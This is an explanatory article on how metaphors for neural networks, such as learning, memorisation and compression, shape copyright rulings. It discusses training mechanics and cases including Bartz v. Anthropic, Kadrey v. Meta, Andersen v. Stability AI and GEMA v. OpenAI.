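# How descriptions of neural networks shape legal and policy rulings

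## What a trained neural network is and what the law asks about it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers set these numbers through a long automatic procedure called training. Neural networks recognise faces, translate documents and, as large language models, produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

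Courts and regulators now face legal questions about what is inside these systems. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) infringes copyright. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in some of those suits; Cooper is a computer scientist. Patent offices, data protection authorities and judges in injury cases also face questions about these systems. Few of the people who decide such matters can inspect a network, and inspection would show them only numbers. They work from short descriptions: that the network learns as a person does, that it is a compressed copy of its training material, that it holds only statistical patterns, or that it is a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings words together by probability without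 reference to meaning. *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (2026), by Smit, a legal scholar at Leiden, traces the main copyright disputes over AI to a handful of such metaphors.

### How training sets the weights

Before a language model is trained, a program splits the training text, often a large share of the public web plus many books, into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle, usually tens of thousands or more. The weights begin as random numbers.

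Training then repeats one short cycle. The program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as its prediction of what comes next. The program checks which token really did come next and works out the error from the probability *p* that the network gave to it:

error = −log₂ *p*

If the network gave the true token a probability of one half, the error is 1 bit. If it gave one in a thousand, the error is nearly 10 bits. Then comes the adjustment. Calculus yields, for each weight, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose a little, and the program moves every weight a tiny step the other way:

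new weight = old weight − step size × rate of rise

The training cycle repeats over billions or trillions of tokens, and the model's predictions improve without anyone entering rules of grammar or facts by hand. Developers want the model to generalise, meaning to perform well on text that was not in the training data. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes this in statistical terms. Each training example is a sample from a much larger range of possible examples, and training is meant to capture the whole range.

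When the developer stops training, the weights stop changing. The trained model consists of a file of these numbers and a specification of how they combine. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights, which fill about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the developer deleted the training text, the model would run exactly as before. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, a short guide from a research centre on AI and law, uses this to distinguish a language model, which relies only on its weights, from a search engine, which queries a database. The weights change again if somebody trains the model further, as developers often do, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

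Most image generators use a network trained on a different task, which is to predict the random noise that a program has added to a picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, with the user's text guiding the result.

### From weights to text

To run a language model, a program turns the user's prompt into tokens and passes them through the network's layers, where the weights determine how strongly each part influences the next. Cooper and Grimmelmann write the model as a function *f* that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A second function, *g*, called the decoding procedure, uses these probabilities to pick one token. The program adds that token to the end of the prompt and keeps running *f* and *g* this way until the answer is complete.

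The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time, apart from small differences that hardware and numerical precision can introduce. Most chatbots instead sample, drawing each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

An invented example shows how much depends on the shape of the probabilities. Suppose a poem contains the line "The lighthouse keeper's daughter counted seven ships before dawn." The training data of Model A contained the poem once. The training data of Model B contained it several thousand times, on poetry sites, in school anthologies and in reviews. A user gives both models the prompt "The lighthouse keeper's daughter counted", and they return these probabilities for the next token:

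| Next token | Model A (flat) | Model B (sharply peaked) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| ships | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| her | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| seven | 0.09 | 0.970 |
| on | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| all other tokens together | 0.50 | 0.010 |

Greedy decoding always produces "the" from Model A and "seven" from Model B. Sampling produces "seven" about 9% of the time from Model A and 97% of the time from Model B. The relative gap widens as the text gets longer, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If each of the four tokens in "seven ships before dawn" had the same probability as "seven" does here, Model B would complete the line in about 89% of attempts (0.97⁴) and Model A in about one in 15,000 (0.09⁴). Over fifty such tokens, Model B would still reproduce the whole passage about one time in five, and Model A in practice never would.

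Users rarely interact with a model directly. Smit compares the model to an engine and the AI system to the car around it. The system may include filters that block certain outputs, so a model can be capable of producing a text that no customer ever receives. It may also fetch web pages and add them to the prompt, as Google's Gemini chatbot does in *Like Company v Google*. That case, brought by a Hungarian publisher, is the first generative AI case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Words that come from a fetched page are not evidence about the model's weights. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann count eight stages in the generative AI supply chain, with companies and users making choices at each, so a sentence whose subject is just "the AI"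 may be unclear about which stage or whose choice it describes.

### Five words with two meanings

Engineers borrowed much of their vocabulary from ordinary speech about people and files, and the words kept their old associations. "Training", for example, suggests teaching a dog with treats. GenLaw accepts the comparison in part, since the procedure does push the network towards a better score, but a dog moves from easy tricks to hard ones, while the network's scoring formula stays the same throughout. In the technical sense, training is only the cycle of prediction, error and adjustment. Lemley and Cooper think that lawyers mostly understand it that way, but the Spanish text of the CJEU press release puts both "trained" and "understand" in quotation marks.

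Engineers use "learning" for the same process when they describe its effect on the network, whose weights change as its error falls. In everyday use, the word implies that someone comes to know something. GenLaw grants that children and models both pick things up by imitating examples, but says the mechanisms differ. For instance, making a network larger tends to improve it, and nothing in a child's development corresponds to that. Smit treats "AI learns" as a metaphor, though he concedes that people who regard the brain as a computer would take it literally. He also observes that people now borrow in the other direction, talking about human memory as though it were a disk from which one could open a PDF. "Training" is the more neutral word because it names only the procedure.

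For Lemley and Cooper, "memorisation" in machine learning means, roughly, that a model places unusually high probability on a specific sequence from its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Neither definition requires intent or awareness, unlike a pupil's memorising of a poem. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorisation from "extraction", in which a user deliberately prompts the model into producing the copy. On their account, memorisation happens during training and extraction only reveals it, so a failed attempt at extraction is some evidence that the text is absent but doesn't prove it.

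A high probability alone does not show that a model has memorised a text. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate next-token prediction with "once upon a", after which a model will probably predict "time". That prediction reflects thousands of fairy tales rather than any one book. Model B's 0.97 for "seven" does suggest memorisation, because nothing about English makes a lighthouse keeper's daughter more likely to count seven ships than eight.

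In information theory, "compression" means describing data in fewer bits. The error formula connects this to prediction. Someone who already has the model needs about −log₂ *p* bits to record a token of probability *p*, so better prediction means a shorter description. Recording "seven ships before dawn" takes about 14 bits with Model A and less than a fifth of a bit with Model B. Every language model is a compressor in this sense, and Lemley and Cooper defend the word on that ground. They add that this does not make the model an archive of its training data. The example supports this, because getting the line back from Model A requires someone to supply those 14 bits from elsewhere, whereas Model B already contains nearly everything needed. In ordinary speech, compression suggests a ZIP file, which returns everything that went into it. That is a fair description of how Model B treats this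 one line, but not of how Model A treats it or how either model treats most of its training data.

The last term, "store", has two senses. A database stores a record at an address where a technician can find it. Lemley and Cooper argue that a model also stores information, because its weights encode facts about the training data that can be measured in bits, but they stress that even the people who build models usually can't say which weights hold what. The claim that "the model stores no text" is true in the database sense but may be false in the second sense.

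### Four levels of description

A model can be described at four levels: the numbers it consists of, the function those numbers compute, its behaviour when somebody runs it, and its use and effects. A statement can be accurate at one level and misleading at another.

Model A and Model B are each a file of several billion numerical weights. Neither file contains letters, and nobody can mark the part of either one that corresponds to the lighthouse poem. A judge who opened both files would find no difference between them that relates to the poem.

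The two models compute different functions. Given the first five words of the line, Model B assigns a probability of 0.97 to the sixth word, and Model A assigns 0.09. These probabilities are properties of the models even if no one ever enters the prompt.

A model's behaviour also depends on the prompt, the decoding method and any filter on its output. Model B prints the rest of the line every time with greedy decoding, about 89% of the time with sampling, and never when a filter blocks published poems. When asked about tax returns, it may give answers that look just like Model A's.

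Use and effects depend on the people who run the model. A teacher might have Model B print the poem for a class instead of buying the anthology, which would cost the poet a sale. A law firm might run the same weights for years to draft letters without ever coming across the poem, and the poet would lose nothing.

These statements do not contradict one another, and on one view the level that a court starts from does much to decide the case.

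### The legal questions

Most of the disputes so far are about copyright. A copy can arise in the dataset that a developer assembles for training, in the weights, or in an output. Lemley and Cooper note that US defendants concede the copying in the dataset and defend it as lawful. Whether the weights are a copy is a harder question, and it matters because if they are a copy of a book, everyone who downloads them makes another.

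In US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Lemley and Cooper point out that, read literally, a work is fixed under the statute only when the author authorised the fixing, so no infringing copy could exist. Courts have ignored this problem. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", including momentary and partial copies. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copying means reproducing a work "in any material form", which includes storing it in any medium by electronic means. A person who imports or sells an "infringing copy" may also be liable.

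In November 2025, a Munich court found that an OpenAI model contained a copy of song lyrics, while the English High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The cases involved different models, media and evidence, as Lemley and Cooper note, and neither ruling is final. The Munich decision is under appeal, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. When Lemley and Cooper wrote, no US court had decided whether a model can be a copy of works it was trained on.

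If there is a copy, it may still be lawful. US courts considering a fair use defence weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. In 2025 two district courts held that training language models on books was fair use, and a third rejected the defence for a company that had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's material.

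The EU has no general defence of this kind. It has a specific exception for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Commercial developers may copy works for mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightholder has not expressly reserved the right. Whether training a generative model counts as mining is disputed (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The question is before the Court of Justice in *Like Company*, but the Court may not answer it in that case. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's adviser considers the training questions hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He also warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional.

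The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means that people are reasonably likely to use. If a model's weights can yield somebody's name and medical history, the question is whether the weights are themselves personal data or only the output is.

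Whether a neural network is a computer program matters in patent law. The European Patent Convention and the UK Patents Act 1977 both bar patents on programs for computers "as such", so an applicant with a new neural network has to show either that it is not a program or that the invention makes a technical contribution beyond being one. US copyright law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a certain result. Lemley and Cooper think that weights would seem to fit this definition, but they find it of little help because Congress never tied it to infringement.

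The last question concerns harm from a model's words. In the United States, the First Amendment limits how government, including the courts, can penalise speech. Product liability law lets an injured person recover damages from the maker of a defective product, often without proving carelessness. A judge hearing a claim about what a chatbot told a user may therefore have to decide whether the words were protected expression or a feature of a product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive settles part of this by treating software as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

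## The view that a model learns as a person does

Nobody needs an author's permission to read a book, remember it or write differently because of it. Some AI developers and some legal scholars say that training a model is no different, because the model goes through a great many texts, picks up how people write and what they know, and then produces new text. On this view, a company that trains a model on novels is like a novelist who learned the trade from them, and owes their authors nothing beyond the price of the books.

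### The argument in its strongest form

The legal part of the argument is based on the limits of copyright. US law gives an author control over a list of acts, including copying, distributing and publicly performing the work. Lemley and Casey (2021), whose article *Fair Learning* gave the argument its scholarly form, point out that reading, watching and discussing a work are not on the list. Copyright also covers only expression, roughly the words or images an author chose, and leaves facts, ideas and methods free for everyone. The Copia Institute, a technology policy group, told the US Copyright Office that none of an author's rights limit how the public takes in a work once it exists, and that the First Amendment protects a right to read (Techdirt, *Wherein The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office There's No Place*).

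Lemley and Casey then argue that copyright can block machines from learning in cases where it does not block people. A person can learn the ideas in a printed book without copying it, but a developer must first put a complete copy in the training set. An owner who can forbid that copy can therefore keep the machine from learning ideas that belong to the public. In their favourite example, the developer of a self-driving car copies a whole photograph of a stop sign but wants only the sign, not the photographer's lighting or composition. They compare this to *Sega v. Accolade*, in which a federal appeal court held that it was fair use for a games company to copy Sega's software to find out how to make its own games run on Sega's console.

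Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey propose a rule they call fair learning. If the purpose of the copying is to reach the unprotected parts of a work, a court should presume that the first fair use factor, purpose, favours the copier. The nature of the work and the amount copied should not defeat the fair use defence, because a machine has to take in the whole work to learn from it. Market harm should defeat the defence only if the use directly interferes with the owner's core market, and lost fees for training licences would not normally count.

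This rule does not require a neural network to resemble a brain. Lemley and Casey say that machines, like people, learn by trial and error, but they also call machines remarkably slow learners that may need millions of examples. They would apply the rule to people too, including the Texaco scientists who photocopied journal articles for the data in them and whose employer lost in court. But they think the fair use question becomes much harder if a developer trains a system to learn expression itself, such as how to write a song in the style of Ariana Grande, because the output may compete with the original. They wrote before ChatGPT, and most of their examples are systems that recognise things, but the case they considered difficult is now the usual one in court.

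AI companies made a looser version of the argument to the Copyright Office, which opened an inquiry in August 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments. Meta wrote that the process behind generative AI "is similar to human learning". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that exposure to existing works shapes a model's new creations much as it shapes a person's. Google likened training to reading a book and learning its facts and ideas, and said that training would raise no copyright question if it needed no copies. Training does need copies. Meta also described training as the extraction of statistical information from language, as The Decoder reported in *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*. Meta's first description compares the model to a student and its second treats training as a calculation, but Meta used both to argue that training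 takes nothing an author owns.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The learning argument received its clearest judicial support in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, which Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided on 23 June 2025. A novelist and two non-fiction writers had sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which contractors cut from their bindings, scanned and threw away. Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned copies in a permanent library, from which engineers chose sets of books for training.

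According to Alsup, the authors themselves made the comparison with a person, arguing that training Claude's models was like training any person to read and write and that they should therefore be able to forbid it. He accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but that charging them each time they read it, recalled it or drew on it "would be unthinkable".

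The authors also argued that Anthropic wanted their creative expression and not just their ideas. Alsup accepted that the company had chosen books for the quality of their writing. But he replied that a person could read the modern classics for the quality of their prose, memorise them and then write in a blend of their styles without breaking the law, because copyright does not extend to methods, concepts or principles.

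The authors' third point was that computers should not be allowed to do whatever people may do. The whole comparison depends on this point, but Alsup gave it the least attention. He said a case the authors had cited was different because it concerned a legal research tool that did not generate text. He then concluded that Anthropic's models, "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", had trained on books to create something different. He called the use "quintessentially transformative". US courts call a use transformative when someone copies a work for a new purpose.

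Alsup returned to the comparison under the fourth factor, market harm. The authors predicted that language models would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed they were right, but wrote that their complaint was no different from a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, the Copyright Act does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Other facts helped Anthropic. The authors did not allege that Claude had given any user a passage that infringed their copyrights, and software filtered the model's output before it reached the public. Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had memorised books almost word for word, but still held that any copies inside the models served a transformative use.

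He ruled separately on three sets of copies:

| Copies | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Made in order to train models | Fair use | New purpose, and no infringing text reached users |
| Scans of printed books that Anthropic had bought | Fair use | Each scan replaced a paper copy, and nobody outside the company received it |
| Pirated books kept in the company library | Not fair use | The downloads replaced purchases, and Anthropic kept the books whether or not it trained on them |

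Comparing the model to a reader did not help Anthropic on the pirated books, since readers also have to buy or borrow what they read. Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but in September 2025, before the trial took place, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's order, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria opened by attacking the comparison with schoolchildren. He said that teaching children to write "is not remotely like" using books to build a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He called the comparison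 an "inapt analogy" and no reason to disregard what he considered the most important of the four fair use factors.

Chhabria's alternative is a theory of market dilution. He agreed that a model could harm authors by reproducing their books, but he did not count lost licensing fees for training, because every fair use deprives the owner of a fee they would have liked to charge. Dilution is a third kind of harm. A model trained on books helps people produce many new books quickly, and these take sales and attention from the originals even if they copy no protected expression. He thought the effect would vary. He doubted that machine-written novels would hurt Agatha Christie, but thought they might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. To assess the harm, he compared a world where companies train on copyrighted books with one where they train models without them, rather than one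 with no language models.

In *Kadrey*, law professors supporting the authors also used the human comparison. They argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading one, so Meta's purpose was the same as any reader's and not transformative. Chhabria rejected this as well. He wrote of the repeated cycle of prediction and adjustment, "This is not how a human reads a book." He added that a tool anyone can use may multiply creative expression in a way that teaching individuals does not. The difference between models and people therefore helped Meta on the first factor, although under his theory of dilution it would count against Meta on the fourth.

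Meta won because the authors had not raised dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment, and mentioned it only in passing, through an expert's report about AI-generated books on Amazon. Nobody showed that Llama could write such books, that they competed with the plaintiffs' titles, how many sales they took, or how much training on copyrighted books had contributed. Meta's expert found that Llama 3's release had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales in the short period studied. Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words from any of the books, even when given prompts designed to extract training text. Chhabria said his ruling meant only that these authors had made the wrong arguments. He expected training without permission to be unlawful in many cases, but he did not decide that question.

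The two judges disagree about whether competition from works that do not themselves infringe counts as harm, a legal question that the comparison to schoolchildren somewhat obscures. Alsup relied on *Sega* for the view that copyright does not shield authors from competition. Chhabria answered that Accolade's games gained nothing from the creative expression in the software it copied, whereas a language model writes better because of the expression in its training books. Meta and the law professors supporting it argued that only infringing outputs should count. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other.

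Commentators were divided. The Authors Guild welcomed his rejection of the teaching comparison and said the *Bartz* court had been wrong to accept it. Authors Alliance, in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), doubted the prediction behind dilution, arguing that the evidence so far suggests AI tends to improve human work rather than replace it. Mass Law Blog suggested that legislation, such as a collective licensing scheme, may suit so broad a danger better than rulings in individual cases.

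### The Copyright Office and the Copyright Alliance

The Copyright Office had rejected the comparison the month before, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). It issued the report as a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one, in which it expected no substantive changes. The report came out during what IPWatchdog called a major leadership shake-up at the Office, in *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025).

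The Office rejected the argument that training is transformative simply because it resembles human learning. It gave two reasons. First, people have no general right to copy for the sake of learning. A student cannot claim fair use to copy every book in the library for her own education, and the Office saw no reason to allow a computer more. Second, training and human learning differ in ways that matter to copyright. People keep only "imperfect impressions" of what they read, filtered through their personalities and memories, while training involves perfect copies and yields a model that creates at superhuman speed and scale. The Office quoted Robert Brauneis, a law professor, who argues that generative training goes beyond the human limits on which the structure of authors' rights depends.

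The first reason is strong, and Alsup's ruling on the pirated library fits it. The second compares the perfect copies on a developer's computers with a student's memory, but those copies correspond to the book on the student's desk. The model's weights correspond to the student's memory, and for most texts they do not yield anything close to a perfect copy. The point about speed and scale does not have this weakness.

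The Office rejected the comparison but did not rule out fair use. In the same report, it said that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative", and that this depends on what the model is for and how the developer deploys it.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright businesses, takes a harder line in *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*. It accepts that such analogies can help explain how AI works but objects to using them in place of legal analysis. Besides repeating the points about scale and market harm, it cites testimony by the novelist David Baldacci. He said that he read everything John Irving wrote and that none of his own novels reads like an Irving novel, partly because, unlike AI, he cannot remember every line. The Alliance notes that people pay to learn, by buying books and tickets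 and funding libraries through their taxes, and that the Copyright Act contains no general exception for learning. It also quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a former executive at the AI company Stability AI, who says authors have always published knowing that other people would learn from their books and accepted this as part of the bargain. He says they never agreed to machines that learn from the books and compete with the authors in bulk.

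The objection about cost does not apply to Alsup's reasoning, since he said that a reader may have to pay for a book and held Anthropic to the same requirement. Newton-Rex's objection is stronger because it explains why permission to learn might reasonably be limited to people even if models learned in exactly the same way. But it would need some support in the law, because US copyright gives authors specified rights, and what they expected when they published does not by itself create new ones.

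### Where "learning" changes meaning

Set out in steps, the popular form of the argument runs:

1. A person who reads a book and learns from it does not infringe copyright.
2. A model in training learns from the books in its training data.
3. The law should treat like acts alike.
4. So a company that trains a model on books does not infringe copyright.

In the first step, "learning" means what happens in someone who reads a copy she has bought or borrowed, and she makes no new copy in the legal sense. In the second step it means training, which involves copying on a large scale. Alsup's order describes a working copy of each book for the training set, a cleaned copy, and a tokenised copy that the program copied repeatedly during training. The third step applies only if the two acts are alike in the respects that matter to copyright, the first of which is whether somebody makes a copy. If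 the neutral word replaces "learns", the second step becomes "a company adjusts a model's weights using copies of books", and the conclusion no longer follows. The companies concede in US courts that they made those copies, so the comparison can at most support their fair use defence.

Lemley and Casey avoid the ambiguity of "learning" by asking what the copier wants. They argue that taking the unprotected parts of a work is lawful and that training takes only those parts, so the copying it requires should be fair use. The second claim is the weakest. They say that someone who copies text to train a language system wants to capture how people put words in sequence, not anyone's turn of phrase. Chhabria answered that people express themselves through word order and word choice, and the Copyright Office said much the same about how writers arrange sentences and paragraphs. Anthropic valued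 books for "good writing" of the kind an editor would approve of, which is hard to describe as an interest in bare facts. Still, a pattern drawn from many pieces of expression need not itself be protected. For example, a reader can work out the rhyme scheme of a sonnet from a hundred sonnets, and no poet holds copyright in that scheme.

Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren supports a different argument, based on effects. Teaching children to write and training a model both add to the number of competing books, so if the first is not a legal harm, the second should not be either. This argument does not depend on whether models learn as children do. Its weakness is that the effects may differ greatly in size.

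In *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post summarising his own article, Smit describes a metaphor that recurs in these debates and comes back like a boomerang. A judge or commentator first describes the model as a person who learns or memorises, then argues that the model should be excused because charging people for learning or memorising would be absurd. Smit finds this argument in *Bartz* and in a remark by the legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz, who wrote that if memorising infringed copyright, memorising a poem could land you in court. Smit considers the argument circular because it assumes the likeness between model and person that the speaker had to prove.

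It would be absurd to bill a child for remembering a poem, but whether a company owes money for copying seven million books is an ordinary copyright question. The word "memorise" makes it especially easy to treat the two cases alike. Alsup wrote that people have memorised books for centuries. In the same order, he assumed that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of books and could recite them. Unlike a person's memory of a poem, a model's weights may be a copy in law.

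The comparison with people can also be used against AI companies. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* and the law professors in *Kadrey* relied on it to argue against fair use. The University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* summarises a law review article that draws a different argument from it: people remember less than models do, quote less by accident and cannot write hundreds of novels a minute, so if learning excuses an AI company that copies books, it should excuse an individual even more readily. Few courts would accept that result, which suggests that learning alone was not the reason for excusing the company.

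### Whether scale makes it a different act

Most objections to the learning view concern scale. Its defenders reply that if reading one book takes nothing that belongs to its author, reading a million books does not either, and that reading faster does not make it copying. Schools teach millions of people to write, and nobody considers that infringement. Lemley and Casey come closest to this position when they conclude that the law should not treat robots and humans differently, and that each should be entitled to learn from a work "in the way they naturally learn". For a machine, that means processing enormous numbers of complete works.

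The reply works against the claim that training is too large and quick to be learning, because size alone does not make one act different in kind from another. But fair use depends on more than the kind of act. A company that trains a model has made copies and needs a defence, and the fourth factor covers the effect on the market, including the effect if everyone did the same. Chhabria quoted the Supreme Court's phrase for this, "unrestricted and widespread conduct". A single book inspired by another seldom does the original much harm, which is why dilution hardly came up in earlier cases. A tool that can produce millions of books could do a great deal of harm even if none of them is a copy.

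To decide whether a model has reduced sales of the plaintiffs' books, a court would need to know whether readers are buying machine-written books instead, and whether the model writes those books noticeably better because it was trained on copyrighted ones. The answer may differ between romances, gardening guides and literary memoirs.

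## The view that a model is a compressed copy of its training data

On the compressed-copy view, training compresses works into a smaller file, roughly as a program turns a recording into an MP3, and the right request can recover them. The weights would then legally be a copy, and anyone who makes, sells or hosts the model would need permission or a defence. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of the authors' books, but still ruled for the company on training. Five months later, a Munich court started from much the same premise and ruled against OpenAI.

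### Why a model that returns a work must contain it

If a chatbot with no web access prints the lyrics of a famous song when given only the title, the lyrics must have come from its weights. The request didn't contain them, the decoding procedure is a short piece of code that picks tokens from a list of probabilities the same way for every song, and coincidence can't explain more than a line or two. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* quotes, in German, the songwriters' side making this argument to the Munich court. They said the matching lyrics were not an independent creation, since nothing magical had happened, but came from training on the songs and storing them in the model.

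Lawyers have long accepted that a copy need not look like the original. Lemley and Cooper note that a computer storing a novel as a string of 1s and 0s holds a copy of it. They say we would still call a JPEG at least a partial copy of a photograph, even though compression discards some of the detail the camera recorded. Courts also don't require two works to match exactly, so a lyric with a few altered words can infringe. On this argument, a model's weights are another file that a machine can turn back into the work.

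Cooper and Grimmelmann, who give the most careful version of this view, conclude that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in the copyright sense. They reject the defence that only users trying to extract the text ever see it, because how much a model memorises depends on its developer's choices. They also reject a comparison with the video recorder, which the US Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell in 1984 although some buyers would use it to infringe copyright. A recorder contains no programmes when sold and copies any programme equally well, while a model is better at producing some texts than others.

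Their claim concerns only the works a model has memorised, and they say expressly that not all learning is memorisation. It supports the statement "this model contains this song" but not "this model contains everything it trained on", though people use the word "compressed" for both.

If the weights contain a copy, Lemley and Cooper explain, making the model is itself an infringement unless fair use excuses it, even if nobody asks for the work. If the weights hold only information from which a program can assemble the work on request, an output may infringe but the model probably doesn't. Copyright law also applies country by country, so a developer that trains in one country and offers its chatbot in another may have copied nothing in the second, unless the weights on the servers there count as a copy.

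### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

Some of the language most useful to the plaintiffs came from the defendants' side. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, said his company had taken a hundred terabytes of pictures, two billion of them, and "squished it down" to a file of two to four gigabytes. He called this "about as compressed as you can get" and said the file could create everything his audience had seen.

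In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI and two other companies in California. In their complaint they called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool" that remixes the work of millions of artists, and alleged that it contained compressed copies of its training images.

The collage and compression claims are separate, and the collage claim is much weaker. A collage maker cuts pieces out of existing pictures, so a viewer can ask where each piece came from. An image generator removes predicted noise and doesn't fetch part of a stored picture at any step. But this objection doesn't answer the compression claim, because a network could work exactly as Stability described and still have weights that return one particular photograph almost unchanged.

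Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case in October 2023. He let Andersen proceed with her claim that Stability had copied her pictures to train the model, but dismissed the claim that the model itself was an infringing derivative work (a new work based on an old one, such as a film of a novel). He told the artists that if they meant to allege compressed copies, they had to define the term and plead facts that made the allegation plausible.

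The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quoted Mostaque and cited academic papers showing that image generators can sometimes reproduce their training images. In August 2024 Orrick let the copyright claims go ahead. He said the claim could survive at that early stage even if the works were present in Stable Diffusion only as mathematical representations. At that point a judge asks only whether the alleged facts would be enough if true, so Orrick did not find that the model was a copy.

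Stable Diffusion worked the same way in both rulings, but the artists had replaced a loose description of it with a more definite one and added evidence. Mostaque's remark was good evidence of how the company talked about its product, but poor evidence that any particular picture by the artists was in the weights, because a file of that size can hold only a small part of the collection in recognisable form. Lemley and Cooper think he almost surely meant compression in the technical sense, in which training builds a compact representation that supports accurate prediction. Most people who heard him probably thought of a ZIP file, from which the original can be recovered exactly.

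### Chiang's blurry JPEG

The best-known image for this view comes from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a February 2023 *New Yorker* essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. It opens with a photocopier at a German construction company that changed the figures on a floor plan. The copier saved memory by storing similar-looking patches only once, so it stored a single label for the areas of three different rooms and printed the same figure in all three, in crisp type. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT compresses the text of the web in a similar way, keeping much of the information but losing the exact wording, and that it makes things up when it fills in lost detail, as a compressed file does. He thought people found ChatGPT impressive partly because it rephrased what it had taken in, and that they would have seen it as a search engine if it had quoted the web word for word.

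People who think training infringes copyright often cite the essay, but it does not help their case much, because a process that kept the gist of a text and lost the words would keep only the part that copyright does not protect.

Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison to a blurry JPEG but add that the blur is uneven. Most of the wording of the training data is lost, but the model has memorised some passages exactly. The Munich judges had to consider nine such passages.

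### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The songs included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" (Chambers, *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*). The case concerned the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

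GEMA's evidence was that anyone could get the song lyrics from OpenAI's models by asking for them. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* quotes prompts such as "What is the refrain of", followed by the song's title. OpenAI replied that its models store no particular texts and only reflect statistical patterns in their training data. It also argued that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model that corresponded to the songs, which nobody can do.

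In its ruling of 11 November 2025, the court declined to choose between the two descriptions. In the translation on datenrecht.ch, the judges wrote that for copyright purposes the detailed working of memorisation "remains open". It made no difference to them whether one spoke of storing the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, of parameters that reflect relationships among all the words in the training set, because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the model.

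The judges could leave the mechanism open because EU law gives authors control over reproduction by any means and in any form. A claimant has to show that the work is present in some form but does not have to explain that form. The judges therefore inferred what the weights contained from what the models did. They rejected OpenAI's account of its technology as a defence without finding it false.

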